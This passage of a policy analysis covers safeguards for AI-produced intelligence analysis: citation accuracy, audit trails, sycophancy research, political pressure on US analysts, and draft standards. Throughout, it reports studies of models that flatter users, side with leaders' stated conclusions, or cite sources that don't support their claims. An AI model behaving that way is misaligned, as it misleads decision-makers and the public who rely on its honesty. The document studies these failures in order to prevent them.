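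Experiments give better evidence about causes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited prompts and ran a model 30 times on each version. One model misdescribed the output of a small computer program in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed two of the program's variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. A full investigation of this kind cost about $1 to $2. Three tools that read models' internal activity did not help predict the effects of such edits.

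Investigators could study a failed intelligence report by removing a suspect manifest from the documents, or the word "suspicious" from the prompt, and rerunning the model to see whether the conclusion changed. They could do this only if the agency had kept the exact prompt, the original documents and a working copy of the model.

For human judgments, a record made at the time is more useful. Practitioners writing in The Cipher Brief propose recording each analyst's judgments about sources as the analyst makes them, and never revising the record afterwards. An agency could then trace a mistake to a particular decision, such as trusting one informer too much.

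### How often citations support their claims

Citations in an audit trail aren't much use if the sources don't support the text. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but those pages supported the claims only 39% to 77% of the time. A reader who opened a link and glanced at the headline would usually be reassured, even when the page didn't support the claim.

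As the limit on searches and other tool uses rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. This test suggests that an agency should check a report more carefully when the model has read more documents, even though it might expect such a report to be better sourced.

The test probably makes the models look worse than they were. An AI judge decided whether each page supported its claim and counted uncertain cases as failures. The researchers also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it, which the model may not have intended. Other tests have given different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94%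 for Claude with search, and a 2026 benchmark on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

Newer models may do better, so an agency should measure how well its own models cite its own documents. Citations would still need checking even if 95% of them supported their claims, because a product with 20 citations would have a 64% chance of containing at least one bad one, assuming errors are independent.

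### Whether readers check

Citations could reduce unwarranted deference by helping readers find mistakes, or increase it by making the text look well researched. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot. Some answers had relevant links, some had links that the researchers had picked at random from other people's questions, and some had none. Participants checked the links on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any. They trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers without links.

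In a study of 4,927 American adults, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) also found that reference links made people trust AI search results more, and by the same amount whether or not the links were valid. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references. The study is small, but the students left most references unchecked even though their task gave them an explicit reason to check.

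Higher trust doesn't always lead to worse decisions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a model's answers, some of them wrong, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. When the answers came without explanations, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. Sources reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which few other remedies have done.

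The sources in that experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they often exposed the model's mistakes. Sources that didn't support the answers might have had the opposite effect. Still, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened one got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of that gap may be because more careful people chose to look.

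Putting the evidence next to the claim may work better than linking to it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people engaged more with sources when the page displayed the evidence, for example in a drop-down panel. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for analysing website visits in which a reader can hover over a figure to see the steps that produced it. Its two experiments had 90 participants each. In the first, every claim was correct, and participants rated the claims as more accurate with this display than with no explanation. In the second, some claims contained errors, and participants rated those claims as less accurate with the display than with computer code or no explanation.

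Participants in those experiments only rated claims about web traffic, so the results may not apply to a minister's decisions. But the design would suit an intelligence product, which could show the relevant line of a cable beside the judgment that relies on it.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that participants who highly trusted a chatbot tended to ask it further questions instead of consulting other sources. An agency should therefore make the audit trail readable without the model that wrote the analysis, since that model could repeat any mistake it made when questioned.

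### How audit trails can fail

An audit trail can go unread for years. If an agency issued 50 products a day and each trail took an hour to examine, it would need more than six full-time reviewers. It could use fewer by examining the trails of all reports that might lead to the use of force and of a random sample of the rest. Software could also flag warning signs, such as a key judgment with only one original source, or an approval given 20 seconds after the approver opened the draft. The experiments with random links suggest that a line such as "full audit trail available" could raise readers' trust even if nobody had examined the trail. An agency should state who checked the trail and what they found, or leave the line out.

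Secrecy also limits who can read a trail. A commander with clearance for a report may not have clearance for the intercepted call behind it, and under the need-to-know rule officials may see secret material only if their work requires it. ICD 206 lets analysts leave out parts of a citation that would raise the product's classification. The AI directive can restrict access further. If a model could reveal classified material it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of any of that material. A reviewer with the right clearances could examine the full trail and pass on only the result, such as the number of original sources. The trail itself would need strong protection because a foreign spy could learn from its prompts what the government was worried about.

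Investigators may not be able to reproduce an answer even with a perfect record of the inputs. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from a US Air Force intelligence staff, points out that identical inputs can produce different outputs. A model's explanations can also vary between runs, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026). After the developer updates or retires a model, nobody may be able to run the old version.

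The audit trail has to include the model's original output. For important questions, the agency could also run the model 20 times on the day of the analysis and save all the answers, so that investigators can see whether the published answer was typical. An agency that runs a model on its own computers can archive a copy of the model, and one that rents access can ask for a contract that requires the provider to keep old versions available.

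Analysts who expect managers to read every prompt might also add "consider all alternatives" for show, and raise their real doubts by phone or with an unlogged chatbot. Good analysis involves trying out ideas that turn out to be wrong, and people do less of this when they feel watched. The danger is greater when leaders are withdrawing products for alleged bias, because they could use a prompt out of context against the analyst who wrote it. An agency could bar managers from using prompts in performance reviews, and open the full trail only to its reviewers or a formal inquiry. These protections should cover analysts' working notes but not a leader's request for a particular conclusion.

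### Before a decision and in a later inquiry

A reviewer may have only minutes to read the audit trail before a decision. The reviewer needs to know whether a model produced the finding, how many original sources it has, whether those sources support it, and who has checked this. The intelligence product can therefore include a short extract from the trail: "A model drafted this judgment. Its three citations come from one informer. An officer outside the team compared the informer's report with the text."

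Unlike a general warning about AI, this extract varies with how well sourced a judgment is. But it can't expose a convincing forgery, because the trail will accurately show that the model read the forged document and that an officer confirmed what the document said.

Investigators in a later inquiry have more time and need much more detail, including unused documents, discarded prompts and early drafts, which the agency has to keep long enough for them to use. When analysts cite something that may disappear, such as a phone call or a chat transcript, ICD 206 generally requires the agency to keep a record for at least one year. For products that specify how long their judgments remain valid, such as National Intelligence Estimates, the agency must keep it for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. The Senate committee's report on the Iraq estimate appeared 21 months after the estimate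 itself, so a one-year limit could leave investigators without the chat in which an error began.

Inquiries can also prevent further mistakes. If an informer turns out to have lied, the agency can search its audit trails for every product that used the informer's claims, including those that took the claims from an AI summary, and warn the recipients.

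## When the decision-maker already holds the conclusion

Stated likelihoods, split panels, red-team objections and audit trails can help a minister who wants to be right, but one who has already decided may want an analysis for something else, such as persuading a cabinet, a legislature or an ally. AI can produce one in minutes. Because the analysis seems to come from a source with no stake in the outcome, it may persuade people who would discount the minister's own opinion.

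### How agreement becomes false confirmation

Suppose a president believes that a foreign government directs a criminal gang. The case for treating an AI analysis as confirmation runs like this:

1. The president believes the claim.
2. An AI system examines the question and agrees.
3. The system would probably have disagreed if the claim were false.
4. So its agreement is independent evidence, and everyone should be more confident in the claim.

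An AI analysis that matches a decision-maker's conclusion supports it only if the system would have reached a different conclusion had the evidence been against it. A president who announces that "the AI analysis reached the same conclusion" doesn't have to show this, and few listeners will think to ask.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the mistake. It multiplies the odds on a claim by the chance of agreement if the claim is true and divides by the chance of agreement if it is false. If the other evidence supports a probability of 60%, for example, the odds are 3 to 2.

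| System | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if the claim is false | Probability after it agrees | Probability after it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 86% | 27% |
| Leans toward the president | 95% | 85% | 63% | 33% |
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 60% | – |

Agreement from the independent system multiplies the odds by 4, while agreement from the system that leans toward the president multiplies them by 1.12, raising the probability by only 3 points. The claim may well be true, but the leaning system's analysis adds almost no reason to believe it. An audience that mistakes this system for an independent one will think the claim is 86% likely when the evidence supports 63%.

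Disagreement from the leaning system cuts the probability to 33%, almost as low as disagreement from the independent system does. It is far stronger evidence than the leaning system's agreement, so a president who discards it and asks again loses the most informative answer the system could give.

Agreement can also fail to be independent when a model behaves sensibly. A president may know something that the documents don't contain, perhaps from a call with a foreign leader, so a model told of the president's view could reasonably move toward it. *BASIL* (2025) tries to separate this from flattery by comparing a model's shift with the one that Bayes' rule would justify. But even a justified shift can't confirm the president's view. Suppose the president is 80% sure, and a model with no evidence of its own answers 80% for that reason. Treating that answer as a second opinion of equal quality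 would count the president's belief twice and raise the figure to 94%.

### Four routes to an agreeable answer

A leading question assumes the claim is true. Asked to "explain how the regime directs the gang," the model may list methods without ever considering whether the regime directs the gang.

Selecting the inputs can produce the desired conclusion even from a perfectly honest model. If an aide uploads the 3 reports that support the claim and leaves out the 9 that don't, a model that reasons well from those 3 should agree with the claim. Nobody can tell from the answer that the other reports were left out.

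An aide can also repeat the query until the independent system supports the decision-maker's conclusion. Suppose the system wrongly supports a false claim 20% of the time, and its errors vary at random between attempts. If the claim is false, five attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one supportive answer, the same as a panel of five such models, and ten attempts have an 89% chance. An audience that sees only the supportive answer should assign the claim a probability of 69% if the aide was willing to try up to five times, and 63% if the aide was willing to try up to ten. Real attempts with one model are less independent than this, though rewording the question or changing the model makes them more independent.

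The last route is sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user. It can occur even when everyone acts in good faith, since a leader who wants an honest opinion may mention their own view in passing, and the model may then agree with it.

Officials used most of these methods long before AI. The forms of politicization Curlee describes include cherry-picking and "indirect" pressure, in which leaders signal the answer they want through repeated taskings and their choice of questions. But human analysts notice when they receive the same question for the fifth time, and they can object, complain or resign. A model in a new session usually has no record of the earlier attempts, and one aide can make all five in a morning.

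### How far leading models side with their users

A user's claimed rank or expertise seems to make little difference to a model's answers. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang et al., 2025) studied how simple opinions sway models and found that varying the user's claimed expertise changed how often any model agreed with false answers by at most 4.4 points. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 downloadable models on 42,000 factual questions. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points when the user claimed to be an expert or said they would be evaluating the response.

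Accuracy fell much further, by 29 points to 28%, when the user presented a wrong opinion as shared with the model ("We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?"). Part of that fall may come from a literal reading of the question, since the prompt had just stated what "we" think. But intelligence analysts habitually begin judgments with "we assess", so an analyst who pastes a draft judgment into a prompt could accidentally come close to the wording that had the largest effect.

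Newer models often resist an obvious request for agreement, but they tend to agree more when the user has already stated a decision. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as job offers and names for a cat. Many recent models agreed less when the user ended with "right?" than when the user asked neutrally. But when the user first said "I've settled on" an option, agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models. For GPT-5.6 Luna, "right?" lowered agreement by 28 points, while the stated commitment raised it by 48. Agreeing was often harmless because these decisions had no correct answer, but a leader who announces a policy and then orders an assessment of it has also stated a commitment.

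*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) comes closest to measuring what happens when a leader asks an AI about a conclusion they already hold. The study used over 11,000 prompts about 349 factual claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each claim without adding new evidence. Two AI judges estimated how probable each prompt and each response made the claim sound. The score is the slope of the model's apparent belief against the user's, measured in log-odds and multiplied by 100. A score of 20 therefore means that the model's apparent belief shifts about a fifth as much as the user's.

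Some prompts were questions and others were tasks. The researchers kept only the tasks where the truth clearly mattered. In their example, a doctor asserts that a patient is in no serious danger and orders a report recommending discharge. The last two columns below use the August 2026 scores to show what probability a model would give a claim when the user seems 95% sure of it, if the model would give the same claim 50% for a neutral user.

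| Model | Score on questions | Score on tasks | Probability after a question | Probability after a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 | 55% | 63% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 | 60% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 | 62% | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 | 70% | 89% |

All 18 models in the study sided with the user more on tasks than on questions. This matters because a leader's office is more likely to order a paper than to chat about a claim. The models also differ enough that whoever picks one can move the answer by 25 points before anyone looks at the evidence. The scores are less certain than the ranking, because one AI judge gave task scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other.

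A model can complete a task without accepting its premise. When asked to write a health sign that overstated a risk, Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign but corrected the figure, while Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggeration. An agency could test whether models make such corrections, using requests like its own.

### What agreement does to certainty

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* used a number game to measure how an agreeable AI affects people's certainty. The 557 participants had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, an AI gave them another sequence.

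When the sequences were drawn at random from all those that fit the rule, 29.5% of participants discovered the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points on a 100-point scale. With GPT-5.1's default behavior, only 5.9% did, and confidence rose by 5.4 points. More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating, which may distort the comparison somewhat, but the gap is very large.

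The paper's mathematics shows how this can happen to a rational person. If a model picks examples that fit a user's theory, and the user takes them for a fair sample, each example makes the user more confident in that theory. But the average belief in each possible theory across many such users does not change, so the group gets no closer to the truth.

The examples can all be true. A model asked about the gang might find six real meetings between gang members and officials. Those meetings fit the theory that the regime gives the gang orders, but they fit ordinary bribery just as well. A reviewer who checked the six citations would find that each source supported its sentence.

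Warnings may not be enough either. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational user talking to a sycophantic chatbot (*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, 2026). The user could still become dangerously confident in a false belief when the chatbot never invented facts, or when the user knew it might be sycophantic. The user was a mathematical model, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

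Agreement also affects how people see the adviser. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 people considered personal conflicts and received advice from an AI that either sided with them or didn't. Those whose AI sided with them rated themselves 25% to 62% more "in the right". They often described the agreeable AI as "objective" or "fair", and in the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, people who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more. Telling people that an AI had written the advice did not weaken the effect. Personal conflicts differ greatly from foreign policy, but a leader who thinks of machines as neutral would probably also mistake agreement for objectivity.

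Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 models, now mostly out of date, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Those people were strangers online who had no reason to please anyone. A leader's subordinates may have strong reasons to please the leader, and no study cited here compares a model with an official whose job depends on the person they advise.

### Pressure on US analysts in 2025 and 2026

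In January 2025, days after President Trump's second inauguration, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. Curlee, who passed on the request as a National Security Council official, writes that it came from the homeland security adviser, Stephen Miller. The request's wording nearly matched the condition for using the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law on wartime deportation. The council concluded that Venezuela's government had not directed the gang. By Curlee's account, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding, and the chair refused.

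Gabbard dismissed the acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy in May 2025, a week after the government released the assessment. Associated Press' *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* (2025) reported that her office said the two opposed Trump, without giving examples, and that Gabbard was working to end "the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community". Curlee also counts 51 former officers whose security clearances the president revoked on his first day, and 37 more people whose clearances Gabbard revoked that August. People who lose their clearance usually can no longer work in the field.

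Curlee has a personal stake, since the administration removed her in 2025. She agrees with the administration that CIA director John Ratcliffe's review of a 2016 assessment of Russian election interference found real problems, including a rushed timetable and the use of a disputed dossier over senior analysts' objections. But she rejects what followed, including a criminal investigation of a former CIA director. When Nawaz and Vela covered her criticisms for PBS in August 2026, a White House spokesperson replied that Trump is "the duly elected president" and can remove any executive branch official. Curlee agreed that he has that authority, but said an intelligence officer's job is to report facts, whatever the president wants to hear.

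There is a good argument for letting elected leaders overrule analysts. Voters can remove a president but not an analyst, and analysts have been badly wrong, as on Iraq in 2002. Leaders also have to decide how much risk a country should accept, which no analysis can settle. A president who says "the analysts put this at 30%, and I am acting anyway" is doing the job openly. But this argument doesn't justify changing the 30% estimate, or ordering a second paper from a compliant AI system and presenting it as independent. Both mislead the legislators and voters whose judgment gives the leader authority.

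Not every departure was a punishment. *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (CBS News) cites a source who said that the employees affected in June 2026 had no tasks or outdated ones. In July, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a much larger cut by the acting director, Bill Pulte. Jay Clayton replaced Pulte in August. By late October, he had made sweeping changes to undo the work of both predecessors, according to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026). Protections that exist only inside the director's office can disappear when the director is replaced.

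### What a leader can switch off

Each of the four remedies has an obvious weakness when the reader wants support:

| Remedy | How it fails | Can a president do this alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and confidence | The president quotes the judgment and drops "low confidence" | Yes, in any speech or meeting, but not in copies that legislators already hold |
| Model panel | An aide asks five models and shows the one that agrees | Yes, unless another office chose the models and keeps every answer |
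| AI red team | The president's staff waive the review as too slow | Yes, under the 2004 law's "as appropriate" wording, but not if a statute required the review |
| Audit trail | The president restricts the log to a few loyal officials | Largely, though a legislature that held the log's latest hash code could detect later changes |

Most of these protections would rest on directives, which the executive branch can rewrite. The independent duty officer who decides on red-team waivers would still work for the president. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* notes that the administration's early moves to reshape the intelligence agencies did not change the related laws. A statute is harder to remove because Congress has to agree, but someone still has to enforce it, and Curlee herself doubts that any reform could restrain an administration willing to bend the law.

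The remedies can also make the problem worse. A leader can point to a 90% likelihood, a unanimous panel and a red team whose objections "did not change the conclusion", and an audience will find the paper more convincing than one without them. But if a leading question or selected documents shaped every answer, none of these adds independent support.

### Safeguards that involve someone else

Leaders must be free to choose the subject, but another office can write the question and choose the documents. It can leave out who asked and what they believe, and replace leading wording with neutral wording. For example, "explain how the regime directs the gang" can become "what is the relationship between the regime and the gang?" The office can also run the question twice more, once with each side's opinion attached. If the model agrees with whichever opinion it receives, its agreement can't be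 used as confirmation. This process would remove most of the sycophancy and leading wording, but leaders would still influence the analysis by choosing the topic, and an aide could still bypass the office by using a private chatbot.

Logging requests exposes repeated queries. A line such as "this was the seventh request on this question, and the first six answers were no" would change how anyone read the seventh answer. Over time, the log could also show how often the system agrees with requesters who turn out to be wrong, a rate needed to apply Bayes' rule. If the system had agreed in 17 of 20 such cases, a reader would know that its agreement is very weak evidence that the requester is right. Calculating this rate requires a record of what the requester believed, which leaders may resist providing. They do need some room to think aloud, so the log could cover formal requests and leave out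 exploratory conversations that nobody cites.

Dissents should stay attached to an assessment wherever it is sent. Curlee proposes a law requiring any recall or substantive revision of an assessment to include written reasons, preserve dissents and go to the congressional intelligence committees. Directors could then overrule analysts, "but not in the dark". For AI analysis, the rule should cover a model's earlier answers as well as human objections. The rule must also apply when a leader makes a judgment public. In July 2026, by her account, the White House released raw reports to support the claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election, contrary to the agencies' joint conclusion. A public version could at least disclose that a contrary assessment exists, even if the details stay secret.

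Curlee proposes giving the ombuds an inspector general's protections and direct access to the oversight committees, which would stop a director from suppressing a complaint. But people may be too afraid to complain. In a later essay for Lawfare, Curlee calls the silence of officials who have suffered retaliation "the rational response" to a system that ruins those who speak. An ombuds who could examine request logs without waiting for a complaint would rely less on people being willing to risk retaliation.

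Legislators are the only group here whom a president can't dismiss. Giving them access also answers the argument from elections, because they are elected too. But they may learn of a problem only after the decision, some may leak, and a majority from the president's party may prefer not to look. Automatic copies of the log would help with the delay, and sending them to the senior members of both parties would stop the majority from keeping the log closed by itself.

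## Rewriting analytic standards for AI-produced analysis

An agency could introduce any of the four remedies by internal memo, but busy people will tend to skip whatever the official standards leave out, because analysts learn to write to those standards and graders score products against them. Several authors have proposed changes to the standards, and Congress is considering bills that would change the law behind them.

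### What the proposals would change

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) sets out what a generative AI tool would have to do for an analyst to use it and still comply with ICD 203. McMahon, a senior US government analyst then on a fellowship at Harvard, focused on two tradecraft standards, separating information from judgments and weighing alternatives.

To meet the standard on information and judgments, the tool must cite original documents so that the analyst can recreate its findings, and mark which words come directly from them. It must also report facts without characterising them. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team watches a suspected spy run red lights and drive the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool that reports only that the suspect drove "evasively" has replaced the facts with an interpretation. The tool may suggest that the driving looks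 like an attempt to shake off surveillance, but it must cite a source that describes such attempts. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool must revise its conclusion. To meet the standard on alternatives, the tool must offer plausible ones and explain why each is weaker than the main judgment.

McMahon recommends an experiment but doesn't report one, so this list sets requirements without showing that any tool meets them. Current models can easily produce the required format. The requirement for citations that an analyst can verify is harder to meet, since cited pages often failed to support the claims in recent tests.

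McMahon also drafted a clause for ICD 203's objectivity standard. It says that analysts who use generative AI to inform judgments "must rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The clause would make clear who is responsible, but it doesn't require analysts to tell readers that they used AI. An analyst who reads a persuasive AI draft and agrees with it could also honestly claim to have used independent judgment. An agency could check that claim only if analysts recorded their own view before opening the draft.

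The British proposals start with the reader of the analysis. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports a study that CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, carried out for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials handled a fictional election threat using the output of an invented AI classifier.

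The officials examined the AI's output much more sceptically than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes. They would use its findings to start an investigation, but wanted other evidence before taking high-stakes action. People with technical knowledge led the discussion, and one official who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

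This is the opposite of what happened with the Chinese ship, where commanders apparently didn't know that AI was involved. Telling readers that AI was involved could therefore replace some over-reliance with under-reliance. The exercise is weak evidence of the size of that effect, because it took place in January 2024, the officials knew that researchers were watching, and a classifier's output is less persuasive than a well-written report.

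Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

- PHIA, which looks after Britain's analytic standards, should set standard wording for AI caveats and a threshold for telling readers that AI was used.
- Products should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request.
- The government's training academy for analysts should find out what training they need.
- Decision-makers and their staff should be offered basic briefings on AI.
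- Before a high-stakes meeting that depends on AI-based intelligence, officials should be offered a short expert briefing.
- The government should accredit AI systems for intelligence work, with each organisation checking whether a system suits a particular problem.

They don't want a label on every use of AI, partly because one interviewee warned that details about a tool could lead readers to give it more weight. Their method for summarising a model's reliability is less convincing. Analysts would reduce the technical measurements to accuracy and consistency, and then to a single "statistical confidence" rating. Like any average, that rating could hide large differences in how well a model handles different tasks.

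A June 2026 research note in the CIA's journal calls for more disclosure than either of these. It recommends that products separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts. It also recommends enforced dissent and devil's advocacy, the use of several models, training, audit logs and reviews after mistakes. The note is short and offers no draft wording. Its rule on separating contributions would be hard to follow literally, because after three rounds of editing nobody can tell which parts of a sentence the model wrote. Identifying the key judgments that a model proposed or drafted would be more practical.

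### What governments have adopted

ICD 203 doesn't mention AI, so the main US rules are in ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers the traceability of AI data and disclosure to recipients. It also makes staff "responsible and accountable" for analysis that draws on AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject an AI system's findings. Agencies must audit their AI systems periodically and, where relevant, design them so that analysts can follow ICD 203 and the sourcing rules in ICD 206.

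ICD 505 covers much of what McMahon and the CIA journal's note recommend, but it leaves analytic bias to ICD 203, which has no rules on bias from a model. Most of ICD 505 also doesn't apply to free public chatbots. ICD 203 binds analysts whatever tool they use, which is the best reason to put the new duties there.

Recent bills have dealt with both analytic standards and AI, but mostly in separate sections. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes proposals for an annual staff survey about analytic objectivity and for training on how to avoid political bias. Neither would require a product to disclose anything about AI. Congress passed a negotiated version of that year's intelligence act as part of the defence authorization act.

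S. 4615, a fiscal 2027 bill before the U.S. Congress, would turn ICD 203's standards into law and change most of the "shoulds" to "shalls". Its section on analytic standards doesn't mention AI, but the director of national intelligence could add to the standards by directive, including clauses on AI. The director could not contradict the standards, and could no longer remove the basic ones without Congress.

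The bill would also require each product to include a section explaining its sources, uncertainties, assumptions, alternatives and changes of view. Products of fewer than 300 words would be exempt, as would material for the President's Daily Brief. These exemptions save time, but they remove the explanation from urgent reports and from the briefing the President reads. A report like the one on the Chinese ship could easily be shorter than 300 words.

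Other sections of S. 4615 cover AI directly. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the intelligence community's chief AI officer would review policies for labelling intelligence that AI has generated or modified. Congress would receive reports on novel uses of AI before agencies deploy them, which could have given legislators advance notice of the CIA's first AI-generated report. ODNI would also have to set a policy for labelling AI outputs that inform lethal targeting, though a plan to board a ship might not count as lethal targeting, even if it involved armed personnel and aircraft.

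Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported in July that the House committee's bill would make the chief AI officer a permanent post in law, and that it was unclear whether anyone held the post. If it is vacant, nobody would be there to lead the labelling review in the Senate bill. There is no public sign that either bill had become law by early December 2026.

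Britain's current Common Analytical Standards came out eleven months after the CETaS study but do not include its proposals on AI. Agencies in both countries may have stricter internal or classified rules.

### The case against more rules

Officials who want faster adoption point out that refusing to use AI also causes intelligence failures. In a foreword to the CETaS study, the chair of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ warned that without AI, analysts "risk drowning in data" and missing new threats. Hughes and colleagues add that an analyst who ignores a useful AI tool may break the existing British standard on comprehensive coverage. Similarly, a section of the U.S. Code instructs the director of national intelligence to set AI policies and standards in order to "accelerate and increase" adoption.

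More rules could also make analysis less useful. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that analysts must guard against tradecraft becoming a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". Leaders can now buy AI-enabled analysis from private companies, and may bypass agencies that take too long. The article still recommends that the standards cover AI data inputs, prompts and the reasons for choosing a model, and proposes building these requirements into the software so that analysts don't have to fill in another form.

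The objection about speed is strong for routine work but much weaker for a report that could send armed personnel onto a foreign ship, because a mistake could do far more harm than an hour's delay for checking. Standards may even speed up some decisions. The officials in the British exercise hesitated partly because nobody could assure them that the system was reliable, and they might have hesitated less with an accredited system that had a published record.

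### Which standards already cover AI

Much of ICD 203 needs no change. The table sorts the directive's requirements by whether a broad reading is enough to cover AI-produced analysis. New wording would clarify an existing duty, while a new duty would add work that no current standard requires.

| Requirement | What the current wording covers | What AI analysis needs |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | Awareness of bias and of existing judgments, which can include a model's | Broad reading |
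| Independence from politics | Analysis shaped to support a policy | New duty: neutral questions and a log of repeated requests |
| Timeliness | Any product | Broad reading |
| All available sources | The sources an analyst used | New words: what the model searched and could not reach |
| 1. Sources and methods | "Methodologies", which may or may not include a chatbot | New words: AI counts as a method if it shaped a key judgment |
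| 2. Uncertainty | Likelihood and the analyst's confidence | New words: keep a model's probability separate from both |
| 3. Information and judgments | The analyst's own assumptions and judgments | New words: a model's inference is a judgment |
| 4. Alternatives | A written discussion of other explanations | New duty: a separate challenge for important judgments |
| 5. Relevance | Any product | Broad reading |
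| 6. Argument | Any product | Broad reading |
| 7. Changes and disagreements | Earlier judgments and differences between agencies | New words: significant disagreement between models |
| 8. Accuracy | Any judgment | Broad reading |
| 9. Visual material | Any chart or map | Broad reading |

McMahon also finds that the standards on objectivity and methods are broad enough to cover AI, but warns that analysts may not know when an earlier system used AI to sort or summarise their material. Analysts therefore could not meet a duty to disclose every use. They can reasonably disclose any AI use they know shaped a key judgment, and agencies can label AI summaries when they store them.

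The third tradecraft standard needs a small change so that analysts present a model's answer as a judgment and show the information behind it. ICD 203 defines a judgment as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions, and a model's answer fits that definition. Without the change, an analyst who asks a chatbot what a ship is carrying may treat the answer as information, like a line from the manifest.

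Agencies need to take on two new duties that don't fit under any existing standard: keeping an audit trail, which Britain's rules on referenced copies already partly require, and naming a person accountable for each product.

### Draft wording for the four remedies

How much checking a product needs depends on how people will use it. Three levels are probably enough: routine summaries, advice on significant policy decisions, and reports that could lead to the use of force, including boarding a ship or detaining someone. A product can move up a level after release. Anyone who wants to use a routine summary to justify force should first send it back for the stricter checks.

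For likelihood and confidence, the standard could read:

> Analysts shall give the likelihood of each key judgment as a standard term with its percentage range, and name the main evidence in the same sentence. If they quote a model's probability, they shall attribute it to the model and give the model's record on similar questions. If the model has no such record, they shall leave its probability out. They shall not present a model's probability as analytic confidence.

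For model panels:

> An agency that puts a question to several models shall choose the models and the wording beforehand and keep every answer. Analysts shall tell readers about any disagreement that could change a key judgment and what evidence would settle it. They shall not cite agreement between models as support unless they report how often those models were right when they agreed in the past.

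For AI red teams:

> A separate model with access to the sources shall make the strongest case against each key judgment. The responsible analyst shall answer that case in writing, and readers shall receive a summary of both. Only a duty officer outside the author's and the user's chains of command may postpone this review, in writing and for a fixed time.

ODNI already requires agencies to report any waiver of its minimum AI risk practices within three days. The same deadline would suit red-team waivers, though an officer should immediately tell the commander who receives the intelligence report about the waiver.

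For audit trails:

> Agencies shall automatically record the documents, prompts, model versions, outputs and edits behind any key judgment that AI substantially influenced. If a tool keeps no such record, analysts shall save their prompts and the tool's answers. Analysts shall also tell readers which key judgments a model drafted, how many original sources support each, and who checked them.

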